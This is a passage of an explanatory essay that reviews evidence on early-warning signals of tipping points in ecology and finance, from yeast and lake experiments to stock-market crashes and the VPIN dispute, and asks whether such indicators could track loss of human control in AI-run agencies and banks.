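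The best combination of indicators also depends on the noise. In *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (2023), Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves designed a composite indicator to give the earliest possible warning under several kinds of noise. They tuned it on a model of a genetic switch and checked it on data from populations of microbes.

Their formulas show how a fixed combination can fail. If disturbances shrink in proportion to the measured quantity, the variance near a fold is σ²√r/4. As conditions worsen from r = 1 to r = 0.25, the variance halves even though the recovery rate also halves. In a composite that adds the two indicators, the falling variance would then cancel part of a real signal. This could happen in an agency where AI takes over more and more cases, if the backlog left to people shrinks and its fluctuations shrink with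 it.

### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Instead of choosing indicators, researchers can train a neural network to recognise an approaching transition. Bury and colleagues did this in 2021 with simulated series, each labelled with the type of transition ahead or with "no transition". Given a new record, the trained network assigns a probability to each label. It can pick up patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss, but its accuracy depends on how closely the new system resembles the simulated ones.

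*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) compares this classifier with older indicators and with the researchers' own network, TipPFN. TipPFN estimates how far a system is from its threshold, and users can give it example records from the same system. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a series approaching a transition above one that is not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

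| System | Trend in variance | Bury and colleagues' classifier | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fold, a type used in training | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Model of a harvested population | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Model of the Atlantic circulation, rate-induced tipping | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Brain recordings before epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
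| Average of 12 systems outside the basic training types | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

On average, the 2021 classifier was no better on unfamiliar systems than checking whether variance had risen. Its score of 0.10 for rate-induced tipping is far worse than guessing, because it usually rated the safe runs as more dangerous than those that tipped. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since the classifier needs at least 500 measurements and received at most 128, stretched or padded to fit.

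TipPFN's advantage comes largely from the examples, which include the known or estimated distance to the threshold. Nobody has such examples for a benefits agency or a bank run by AI. On the simulated systems, TipPFN also received extra variables with information about the changing conditions, while the older methods did not receive them. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops such methods.

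Sevinchan and colleagues also report that TipPFN detected instability in a power grid two minutes before the failure became apparent. But this record ended in a blackout, so we can't tell from it alone how often TipPFN would raise an alarm on an ordinary day.

A narrower task gave better results. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) describes a classifier that detects only flickering. It distinguished flickering from mere changes in variance in six simulated systems that were not in its training data. But all six had only one variable, so they were much simpler than an organisation.

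Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that classifiers remain prone to false alarms outside their training data. They add that some classifiers give a 100 per cent probability of tipping long before it happens, which is hard to interpret when people could still change the conditions.

Training a classifier on simulated transitions assumes that the real system has such a transition at all, as Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from the past*. Making the classifier more accurate would not remove this problem. A high probability means that a record more closely resembles the simulated systems that tipped than those that did not. The network must assign one of its labels even when none fits. The bank that steadily hands over its lending decisions has no equilibrium, but a classifier might well mistake its high autocorrelation for an approaching fold. The probability also depends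 on how many of the training series tipped, which the programmer chooses.

Ma and colleagues trained classifiers on a system's own history instead. They split the time between past transitions in half, labelled the first half "neutral" and the second "pre-transition", and generated thousands of artificial variations of each. The probability of "pre-transition" rose in all 12 test records, which included ancient losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean and the ends of ice ages. Variance rose in nine of them and autocorrelation in seven. The method does not assume any particular type of threshold, but it works only on systems that have already tipped at least once. Because all the training data come from periods that ended in a transition, the classifier learns to tell early from late but is never trained on a system that stays stable.

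So evidence that a second lasting state exists must come from elsewhere. In the benefits agency, it could come from a branch that lost half its caseworkers, hired and trained as many replacements, and still took far longer to correct errors than it did before the losses.

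## The record in ecology

Ecologists have found early-warning signals before collapses in laboratory populations and in one deliberately disturbed lake. In long records from natural lakes, the same indicators have done little better than chance. An AI-run system is more like the natural lakes, because in both many things change at once and nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is one.

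### Yeast with a known threshold

The most tightly controlled test used yeast. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside the cell, so each one feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have processed. A sparse population therefore grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues used this effect to create a tipping point in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012). Every day they moved a small fraction of each population, such as one part in 750, into fresh sugar solution. Dense populations grew back, but those below a critical density shrank until they died out.

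The team repeated this at eight dilution factors. Raising the factor, which works like raising the death rate, brought the stable and critical densities closer together. At a factor of 250, every population survived. From 500 to 1,600, survival depended on the starting density. At higher factors, the two densities had merged in a fold bifurcation, and every population collapsed.

To look for warning signs, the team kept at least 46 populations at each dilution factor and recorded their densities for five days. The standard deviation of the densities began to rise substantially at a factor of about 1,000 and eventually more than doubled. Above 1,200, the typical duration of a fluctuation rose from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, did not change consistently.

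The large number of populations made these signals much easier to detect. If fluctuations last two days, the autocorrelation between daily measurements is about 0.6. By the formula in the previous section, an estimate from five days of data on one population would have a standard error of roughly 0.36, and pooling 46 populations reduces this to 0.05. A national benefits agency can't be replicated in this way, although an agency with many similar branches comes closer to having replicates. The experiment also doesn't show how many days of warning the signals would give in a declining population, because each population stayed at a constant dilution factor.

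In a separate test, Dai and colleagues exposed populations to a very salty solution for one day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones died out. The highest factor tested was 825, below the level where the fluctuations began to grow substantially. A large shock could therefore destroy a population whose indicators still looked normal.

### Water fleas and the value of a control group

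Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gradually reduced the food of some water flea populations and kept others in constant conditions. Four indicators showed signs of the approaching threshold as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the underfed populations reached it. The populations in constant conditions showed no such pattern. The underfed populations reached the threshold after about 300 days, and the last of them died out on day 416, according to the University of Georgia's *Study may help predict extinction tipping point for species*.

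This threshold differed from the lake's because, as food declined, the size at which the population could sustain itself fell smoothly to zero, just as it did in the earlier example of harvesting a fixed fraction of a population. Dai and colleagues point out that such a transition is not catastrophic. The experiment therefore confirms that recovery slows as a population weakens, but it does not show that slowing warns of a sudden collapse.

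Drake and Griffen needed the control group to detect the warning. When they analysed the underfed populations alone, fluctuations left over from before the food shortage obscured it. An agency would likewise need records from before AI took over its decisions, or from similar branches where caseworkers still make them. In the university's announcement, Drake said the experiment had shown only that critical slowing down can happen in populations, and that the real world is much noisier than the laboratory.

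### Error rates, and what body size added

In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) measured how often early-warning signals are right. They studied *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, and fed each population about 300 prey a day. From day 18, they cut the supply steadily to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days for some populations and left it unchanged for others. Every day they removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the predators in it and measured their width.

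The researchers counted a population as having crossed its threshold once it could no longer replace its losses and did not recover before extinction. They analyzed the 20 days before that point in 16 populations, and a 20-day period in 10 populations with constant food. Any warning in the constant-food group was a false alarm.

Clements and Ozgul tested all 127 possible combinations of seven indicators. Five came from the daily counts, including autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The other two were the average body size and how much it varied. For each combination, they calculated how many standard deviations each indicator was from its own average so far, and added up the results. A warning occurred when the total rose more than one or two standard deviations above its running average.

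With the threshold at one standard deviation, warnings came as early as 16 days before the transition, but more than half of the stable populations also triggered one. At two standard deviations, the false-alarm rate fell to about 10 per cent, and the hit rate was at most 65 per cent.

At the stricter threshold, adding body size produced more true alarms and fewer false ones, with warnings up to 11 days ahead. About 85 per cent of the most reliable combinations included body size. At the looser threshold, adding it barely changed the false-alarm rate but tended to make both true and false alarms come earlier. The best combination overall was average body size, its variation, and the coefficient of variation of the counts, without autocorrelation.

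Body size helped because it added new information, whereas variance and autocorrelation are both calculated from the same counts. The predators changed size because food was running out, so their size tracked the pressure itself rather than critical slowing down. In the benefits agency, the equivalent would be to record caseworkers' scores on test claims alongside the backlog. As Clements and Ozgul say of body size, such a measure is useful only if there is reason to expect it to respond to the particular pressure.

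The error rates are less certain than they look. There were only 10 stable populations, so a 10 per cent false-alarm rate means one false alarm, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.3 to 45 per cent. Clements and Ozgul also used the same populations to choose the best of 127 combinations and to report its performance, which makes it look better than it would on new populations.

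False alarms also accumulate over time. Clements and Ozgul note that even a stable system will cross a fixed threshold if people watch it for long enough. If the chance of a false alarm were 10 per cent for every 20 measurements, an agency that checked its backlog weekly would have a 42 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in two years.

Recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) gradually poisoned populations of *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism. As theory predicted, the organisms' behaviour changed first (they moved more slowly), then their body shape and finally their numbers. But in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that the standard signals did not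 predict an epidemic that warming set off in their experiment.

### Peter Lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter and colleagues (2011) spent three years gradually adding predatory fish to Peter Lake, a small lake in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, to destabilise its food web. The predators eat smaller fish, which allows the tiny animals that those fish feed on to multiply and eat more algae. Seekell (2023), who took part in the research, describes this chain of effects as a type of regime shift, a lasting change in how an ecosystem works.

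The team also monitored a neighbouring lake over the same period, without adding fish to it. A hot summer or a wet spring would affect both lakes, so a change in Peter Lake alone suggested that the fish were the cause. Warning signals appeared there more than a year before the shift was complete, but the food web was already reorganising by then, so the signals gave advance warning only of how the shift would end.

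The experiment shows that the signals can appear in a whole ecosystem outdoors. It compared only one disturbed lake with one undisturbed lake, so it cannot provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The researchers also knew what was disturbing the lake and took measurements throughout the food web. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says the method requires intense, continuous monitoring of a lake's chemistry, physical properties and living things, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. In a later experiment in Peter Lake, researchers stopped adding nutrients when they detected a warning.

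### Long records from natural lakes

Managers of natural lakes rarely have such data. *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) tested the indicators on ordinary monitoring records from five lakes in Europe and the United States. All five had gone through abrupt, lasting shifts with well-understood causes. Dakos, a co-author, had helped develop the standard procedure described in the previous section.

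The team examined 16 records, each ending at a shift in a variable such as water clarity or the abundance of one species. It calculated four indicators for each record: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness, and the ratio of slow fluctuations to fast ones. In 44 per cent of the 64 tests, the indicator moved in the wrong direction. The table compares the results with those expected if a coin toss decided each indicator's direction.

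| Result | Observed | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the indicator moved as predicted (of 64) | 36 | 32 |
| Records in which at least one indicator did (of 16) | 14 | 15 |
| Records in which autocorrelation and standard deviation both did (of 16) | 5 | 4 |
| Records in which all four did (of 16) | 1 | 1 |

At least one of the four indicators gave a warning in 14 of the 16 records. This is weak evidence that the indicators work, because four coin tosses would produce at least one head 15 times in 16 on average. The comparison is rough, since the indicators are not independent. Gsell and colleagues also compared each trend with simulated records that had no approaching transition. Only three of the 64 trends stood out from the simulations in more than half of the window lengths they tried.

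Lake Veluwe, the Dutch lake whose recovery took decades, was one of the five. Gsell and colleagues used a measure of how much light was blocked by mud and other material apart from algae. None of the four indicators gave warning before the water cleared in the 1990s.

Some indicators moved in the predicted direction more than ten years before a shift. But in 17 cases the trend was already present in the shortest stretch of data the team tested, three years. A manager who saw such a trend could not have known whether the shift was one year away or ten.

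Gsell and colleagues had no records from similar lakes that did not shift, so they could not measure how often the indicators would raise a false alarm. Because of the prosecutor's fallacy, using only records that end in a shift tends to make indicators look more reliable than they are, but the indicators still performed poorly.

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, examined a broader set of data, with 126 records of 55 species and other groups of organisms from seas and fresh water. Gsell and colleagues say their findings agree with earlier work on such non-linear changes.

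O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton data from nine lakes around the world. Of their records, 44 led up to a tipping point of the lake type and 242 did not, so they could measure both missed tipping points and false alarms. To favour the indicators, they removed trends and seasonal patterns using the method that worked best for detecting the transitions.

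The most successful approach combined several plankton records and added new data step by step. It classified 59 per cent of cases correctly with monthly data and 71 per cent with yearly data, but the margins of error included 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. The standard moving window, applied to one yearly record at a time, was right in 29 per cent of cases.

The next table gives hit rates and false-alarm rates for some individual methods, with the laboratory result for comparison. The combined indicator finds the mixture of plankton records with the strongest autocorrelation. EWSNet is a neural network trained on simulated transitions.

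| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clements and Ozgul, laboratory, two standard deviations | up to 65% | about 10% |
| O’Brien and colleagues, combined indicator, monthly data | 62% | 51% |
| O’Brien and colleagues, combined indicator, yearly data | 70% | 48% |
| O’Brien and colleagues, EWSNet without rescaling, monthly data | 92% | 80% |
| O’Brien and colleagues, EWSNet with rescaling, monthly data | 12% | 23% |

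Random guessing produces equal hit and false-alarm rates, so the gap between them matters more than either rate alone. The gap was up to 55 percentage points in the laboratory. With monthly lake data, it was 11 points for the combined indicator, which O'Brien and colleagues found the best across all conditions.

EWSNet warned of almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether the programmers had rescaled its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the version with more alarms could still be useful where missing a transition is worse than acting needlessly. But a rule based on that version would restrict AI in four out of five stable organisations, so a permanent restriction would achieve nearly the same result without monitoring.

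### How often ecologists find thresholds

Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues looked for thresholds in 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing (*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, 2020). The effects came from 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

If ecosystems respond weakly below a threshold and strongly above it, responses should vary more as the pressure rises, and they may form two clusters. In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. Its spread changed significantly in eight, but the pattern fit a threshold in only three: the effects of warming on corals, of land use on mammals, and of fertiliser on microbial respiration. None of the 36 showed two clusters.

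Hillebrand and colleagues then simulated data with known thresholds and found that moderate noise was enough to hide them. Their results therefore show that researchers seldom detect thresholds even with thousands of experiments, not that thresholds are rare. A reply, *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* (2021), argues that the findings are compatible with many ecosystems having thresholds. *Special feature: measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets*, a 2021 overview, adds that longer records, such as those in sediments, show several past reorganisations of ecosystems.

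Hillebrand and colleagues warn that people who expect a threshold will underestimate the damage that smaller pressures do. In their data, even the weakest pressures sometimes came with more than fivefold changes. Similarly, a benefits agency could refuse thousands of valid claims without approaching a tipping point. A rule based on tipping points therefore cannot replace ordinary limits on errors.

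### Why performance falls outside the laboratory

Field records are usually short. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, the records available for analysis covered 9 to 30 years, with a median of 17. The calculation in the previous section showed that detecting a halving of the recovery rate takes about 104 measurements in each of two windows. Yearly records of this length fall far short of that, and monthly records would have to cover more than 17 years.

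Measurements can also be too far apart. Plankton reproduce within days, but many monitoring programmes sample them once a month, so autocorrelation may stay near zero even if recovery slows. Gsell and colleagues found low and sometimes negative autocorrelation in many records and suspect that infrequent sampling was the reason. However, the indicators failed about as often with fortnightly as with monthly data, so sampling slightly more often would probably not have been enough.

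Researchers in the laboratory change one pressure and hold everything else constant, but in a lake several pressures change together. In Lake Müggelsee in Germany, nutrient levels fell while springs became warmer, and the two changes had opposite effects on one type of cyanobacteria. Gsell and colleagues suggest that when processes overlap, one can suppress the rise in variance that another would cause. Similarly, stronger automatic checks can hide the loss of caseworkers in the benefits agency.

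The theory also doesn't cover many abrupt shifts. O'Brien and colleagues studied the plant-like and the animal plankton separately in each of their nine lakes, for a total of 18 cases. Only four cases met all four of their criteria: an abrupt change over time, an abrupt response to a small change in conditions, two clusters of values, and evidence of hysteresis. In the others, the plankton changed smoothly, stayed stable, or shifted abruptly without meeting all the criteria. The two kinds of plankton in a lake sometimes behaved differently, so a warning can depend on which kind people monitor.

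O'Brien and colleagues call these classifications a best guess, because hysteresis becomes visible only if the pressure eases. This makes the signals hard to use in advance, since people may have to see a system tip and partly recover before they know whether the theory applies to it.

### Resilience and forecasting

Defenders reply that the signals measure resilience, a system's ability to withstand disturbances, and that critics wrongly test them as forecasts of when a system will collapse. Scheffer made this argument in the magazine Resource (2017), in response to the study by Gsell and colleagues. He said that researchers can never predict a shift, because chance plays a part in it, but can measure whether a system is losing vitality. To avoid misunderstandings, he and his colleagues now speak of "indicators of resilience" instead of early-warning signals.

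Scheffer is right about the role of chance. In the yeast experiment, a population's survival depended on its dilution factor and on whether a salt shock arrived, and no measurement of the yeast could have predicted the shock. If a lake loses resilience but then happens to have ten calm years, a warning about it is not a false alarm in the same sense as a warning about a lake that was stable all along.

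The reply does not explain all the failures. If the lakes that Gsell and colleagues chose were losing resilience before they shifted, a good measure of resilience should have shown it, but the indicators moved in the wrong direction almost half the time. Either the indicators measured resilience badly or the lakes shifted for other reasons, and a manager looking at the same data could not have told which. Renaming the indicators also does not remove the need for error rates, because a rule that restricts AI when resilience is low needs to distinguish low resilience from noise just as reliably as a rule based on forecasts.

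O'Brien and colleagues accept the shift towards resilience but recommend different tools. Some newer methods use the data to estimate how strongly the species in a community affect one another, then calculate whether a disturbance would grow or die away. These methods do not assume a tipping point lies ahead. O'Brien and colleagues report that one of them accurately identified vulnerable periods in fish communities. Such methods would require records of several interacting variables, which in the benefits agency might be the backlog, the number of overrides and each reviewer's workload.

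Gsell expects better data to bring progress. She told Resource that her team had worked with measurements taken every week or two, which makes robust indicators hard to find, and that new equipment can record ecological data daily or even hourly. Many AI-run systems already log their decisions by the second, which may give them an advantage over lakes, but frequent records do not solve the problem of several pressures acting at once.

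The field's current assessment is close to Scheffer's position. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, published in June 2026, recommends treating the indicators as probabilistic assessments of changing resilience and combining them with other monitoring and knowledge of how the particular ecosystem works. It concludes that they are not yet a working forecasting tool. Even a correct signal shows only that a system is becoming less stable, not when it will change, how much, or into what.

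## The record in finance

Financial markets have much better records than lakes. Daily price records go back more than a century, and those for recent decades include every trade. Computer programs do much of the trading, so some markets already resemble AI-run systems. Even with these data, researchers have found little evidence that markets recover more slowly from disturbances before they crash.

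### Crashes without slowing

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) covers the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 in the Dow Jones, and two or three of these in each of four other stock indices (the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ in the US, Germany's DAX and Britain's FTSE). For each crash, the researchers took about four years of daily prices, stopping at the market's peak to leave out the fall itself. They then removed the trend and measured variance and autocorrelation in a moving window of 500 days. Variance rose before the crashes, most clearly in the Dow, but autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none.

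Stronger disturbances alone can produce this pattern. Guttal and colleagues conclude that markets crash when growing noise pushes them out of a state that is still stable, so crashes are not critical transitions. They reproduced the pattern in a model with two stable states by increasing the noise while keeping conditions fixed. The model shows that growing noise could explain the data, but not that real markets have two stable states. It also leaves open whether the noise comes from outside news or from traders.

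Rising variance could still be a useful warning, whatever causes it. In 115 years of Dow prices, Guttal and colleagues found 16 episodes in which variance rose very steadily. They matched nine of these to economic crises and classed seven as false alarms, but their criteria for a match were loose. They counted an episode that began in 1926 as a warning of the 1929 crash, and one that began in December 1995 as a warning of the crash in March 2000. If a crash had to follow within a year, nine of the 16 would be false alarms. They also matched an episode to a 1983 crisis in Israel, which has no obvious connection to the Dow.

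Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, used shorter periods because they expected any slowing to develop over months. They calculated how autocorrelation changed over the last 200 and the last 500 trading days before four crises. For each case, they shuffled the daily price changes to create 1,000 artificial series and calculated the percentage with a trend at least as strong as the real one. The table shows these percentages, and a low figure is evidence of slowing. The TED spread measures how risky banks consider lending to each other, and the VIX measures how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate.

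| Crisis | Series | Last 200 days | Last 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, 1987 | S&P 500 | 4.5% | 83.8% |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | 66.8% | 25.1% |
| Dot-com crash, 2000 | NASDAQ | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | S&P 500 | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | TED spread | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | VIX | 87.2% | 82.5% |

Only one of the 12 results is below the customary 5 per cent significance threshold. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result 46 per cent of the time. Diks and colleagues found that the slowing before Black Monday persisted across many window lengths and smoothing bandwidths, but autocorrelation fell over the last 500 days before the crash. The evidence for slowing is therefore weak even in the best case.

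*Are Critical Slowing Down Indicators Useful to Detect Financial Crises?*, by Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti, also reports mixed results for the 2008 crisis, using data from ten European stock exchanges and the United States.

### Why prices are a poor test

Prices may lack the equilibrium that the theory requires. If a share price predictably returned to a certain level after each disturbance, traders could profit by betting that it would do so, and their trades would remove the pattern. Diks and colleagues note that economists usually model prices as close to a random walk, in which each change adds to the last and nothing pulls the price back.

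Removing the trend from a random walk creates a recovery that does not exist in the market. If an analyst subtracts the average of the latest w prices from each price, the remainder has a lag-1 autocorrelation of

1 − 3 / (2w − 1)

This is 0.84 for a 10-day average and 0.92 for a 20-day average. The apparent recovery rate depends entirely on the analyst's choice of w.

Signals can also appear far from any threshold when parts of a system influence each other unequally, as Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024) show in *Illusions of Criticality*. Suppose that a large fund's selling, y, strongly affects small traders' selling, x, but not the reverse:

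dx/dt = −x + 10y

dy/dt = −2y

The two recovery rates are fixed at 1 and 2, but if the fund's selling rises by one unit, small traders' selling climbs to 2.5 units before it dies away. If the fund's influence grows, the variance and autocorrelation of x both rise, even though neither recovery rate has fallen. Troude and colleagues list financial markets among the systems with such lopsided influence. AI-run systems may have it too, because one software supplier can affect hundreds of branches that have no influence on the supplier.

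### Crypto, Tokyo and retail investors

The newest studies use more detailed data. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) examines seven crashes in Bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025. Many traders in this market borrow to place larger bets. When their losses pass a limit, the exchange automatically sells their positions, which lowers the price and pushes other traders past their limits. On 10 October 2025, after a surprise announcement of US tariffs on Chinese goods, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within hours.

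Garcia Seuma tested 39 combinations of settings for each of the seven crashes. Before five of them, the autocorrelation of the price rose significantly in 67 to 85 per cent of combinations. Before the other two, which followed sudden tariff news, it did so in 3 and 10 per cent. This fits the theory, since a sudden shock leaves no time for gradual slowing. Garcia Seuma treats the division into two types of crash as a hypothesis, because it comes from the same seven crashes.

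The study did not check how often autocorrelation rises like this on ordinary days. If it rises on half of them, it would also rise before at least five of seven crashes 23 per cent of the time by chance. Garcia Seuma did compare one other indicator, the variance of the ratio between aggressive buying and selling, with 300 ordinary periods. This variance fell before all six crashes for which there were data, whereas the usual warning signal is a rise. Taken together, these downward trends were stronger than those in the ordinary periods, but two of the six were within the normal range.

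The October 2025 crash also shows the danger of learning from one event. Autocorrelation rose in the total value of open bets but not in the price, which suggested that analysts should monitor borrowing. In the August 2024 crash, autocorrelation rose in the price but not in the total value of open bets.

*Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability* (Ito, Hasada and colleagues, 2026) used data on individual participants in the Tokyo Stock Exchange from November 2019 to December 2020. The researchers grouped the accounts into 186 participants, chose those whose activity had become more variable before four of five turbulent days, and checked whether the same happened before the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested each of the five days. The signal generally rose several days ahead, most clearly in January and August 2020, but it was hard to read during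 the pandemic turmoil in March. The January signal may have reflected preparations for a scheduled settlement date two days later. The researchers have not set an alarm level, so their method has no false-alarm rate yet.

In *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026), autocorrelation and variance in individual investors' orders barely predicted changes in how institutional orders affected prices. The scores were between 0.504 and 0.560, where 0.5 is guessing. The paper attributes this to herding that starts too suddenly to give a warning. Another possible reason is that each window had only 20 daily values, which gives the autocorrelation a standard error of about 0.2.

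### Four and a half minutes

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by a commissioner at a US regulator (Chilton, 2010).

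The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology reports in *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It therefore sold faster whenever other traders traded more, even if they were trading in panic. The same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of the price.

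High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, according to CNNMoney (2010). But the E-mini then fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

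People had too little time to work out what was happening and agree on a response, but an automatic rule they had set in advance paused trading. The crash itself triggered the rule, which gave no early warning. One event also cannot show how much further prices would have fallen without the pause.

Monitoring the fastest programs might not have given early warning of the crash, because programs can behave as usual while the market becomes unstable. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading records from that day with records from the three days before and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell.

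### The dispute over VPIN

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) argued in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* that their indicator, VPIN ("volume-synchronized probability of informed trading"), had risen in the hours and days before the crash. VPIN measures how one-sided trading is. One-sided trading can be a sign that some traders know more than the market makers, who earn money by always offering to buy and sell. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed people, and if they fear such losses they may withdraw, leaving nobody to buy when others want to sell.

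To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume, such as 40,000 contracts, and estimates how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. The imbalance is the difference between the two divided by the size of the bucket. A bucket with 26,000 contracts from buyers and 14,000 from sellers has an imbalance of 30 per cent. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent buckets.

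Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN was in the top 10 per cent of its past values by 11:55 a.m. and reached its highest level by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated it from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. They found that VPIN had exceeded its pre-crash level on 26 earlier days, about once a month, and reached its record only after the crash.

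Andersen and Bondarenko also found that VPIN largely reflects how busy the market is. In the original version, all the trades in a minute count as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. Suppose a bucket holds 40,000 contracts and 4,000 change hands each minute. The bucket takes ten minutes to fill, and the rises and falls partly cancel out. If the price were equally likely to rise or fall each minute, the average imbalance would be 25 per cent. If volume grows to 40,000 contracts a minute, a single minute fills the bucket and the imbalance is 100 per cent, whoever is trading. When they replaced the minutes with blocks of equal volume, VPIN's link with volatility reversed, and higher values went with calmer markets.

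In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), Easley and colleagues introduced a different way of classifying trades. By Andersen and Bondarenko's calculations, this version of the measure had been higher on 49 days before the crash. In a rejoinder, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) called the criticism incorrect, said that independent research refuted it, and accused Andersen and Bondarenko of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate".

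The reply to this rejoinder appeared in the same volume of the journal, and neither side conceded. In a working-paper version, *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), Andersen and Bondarenko accept that VPIN is correlated with later volatility. They object that any measure of current turbulence would show the same correlation, because volatility tends to persist. VPIN added no predictive power once they took current volume and volatility into account.

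Their case is stronger for anyone designing a rule. Easley and colleagues had suggested temporarily halting trading whenever VPIN was in the top 10 per cent of its values. With the newer version, trading would have been halted on 16 per cent of days, or about 40 days a year. A new indicator of human control should also be tested on whether it predicts anything that simpler figures, such as the backlog, do not.

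### When people act on the warning

A published warning can change what it predicts, an effect called reflexivity. Diks and colleagues give this as one reason why markets may differ from natural systems. Traders form expectations and respond to news, including news of a coming crisis, while the plants in a lake do not react to forecasts about it.

Traders who believe a warning of a crash may cause it by selling at once, or prevent it by reducing their debts while there is time. Easley and colleagues hoped for prevention. *The Exchange of Flow Toxicity* (2011) proposes a contract whose value would follow VPIN, which market makers could use to insure themselves against one-sided trading. This might encourage them to stay in the market, but a market maker who saw VPIN rising could equally decide to leave sooner.

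Traders can also erase the signal by reacting to it. If they always sell as soon as variance rises, the slow build-up that used to precede crashes may no longer occur, and an indicator tested on old data will fail.

Successful prevention also makes warnings look less accurate than they were. Suppose that 100 agencies receive a warning, 20 of them would lose human control if nobody acted, and managers prevent the loss in 15 of those. Only five agencies lose control, so the warning appears to have been false in 95 cases, although it was false in only 80.

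An indicator of human control would probably be reflexive too, but less likely to cause what it warns of. In a market, each trader gains by selling before the others, so fear spreads quickly. Caseworkers at a benefits agency have no comparable reason to rush, and managers have months to hire and train people. But if caseworkers conclude from the published figures that they no longer matter, the best ones may leave, which would make the agency less able to correct errors. Managers could also improve the figures without improving control. In a market run by AI, trading programs could read the indicator and respond within seconds, so the danger would be as great as with VPIN.

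### A warning tied to bank capital

The clearest example of an indicator tied to a rule comes from banking. Basel III, the international agreement on bank regulation that followed the 2008 crisis, includes a countercyclical capital buffer. This lets regulators require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money in good times, so that the banks can absorb losses in bad times. Regulators set the buffer using the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide. The gap is the difference between a country's total private debt, as a percentage of GDP, and the long-term trend of that percentage.

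Under the Basel Committee's 2010 guidance, the buffer starts when the gap exceeds 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum at 10 points. The maximum is 2.5 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. In between, the buffer as a percentage of these assets is

2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

If debt is 150 per cent of GDP and the trend is 144 per cent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 per cent. Banks normally have up to a year to comply with an increase in the buffer, so the gap has to reach the lower level well before a crisis. Regulators can release the buffer immediately.

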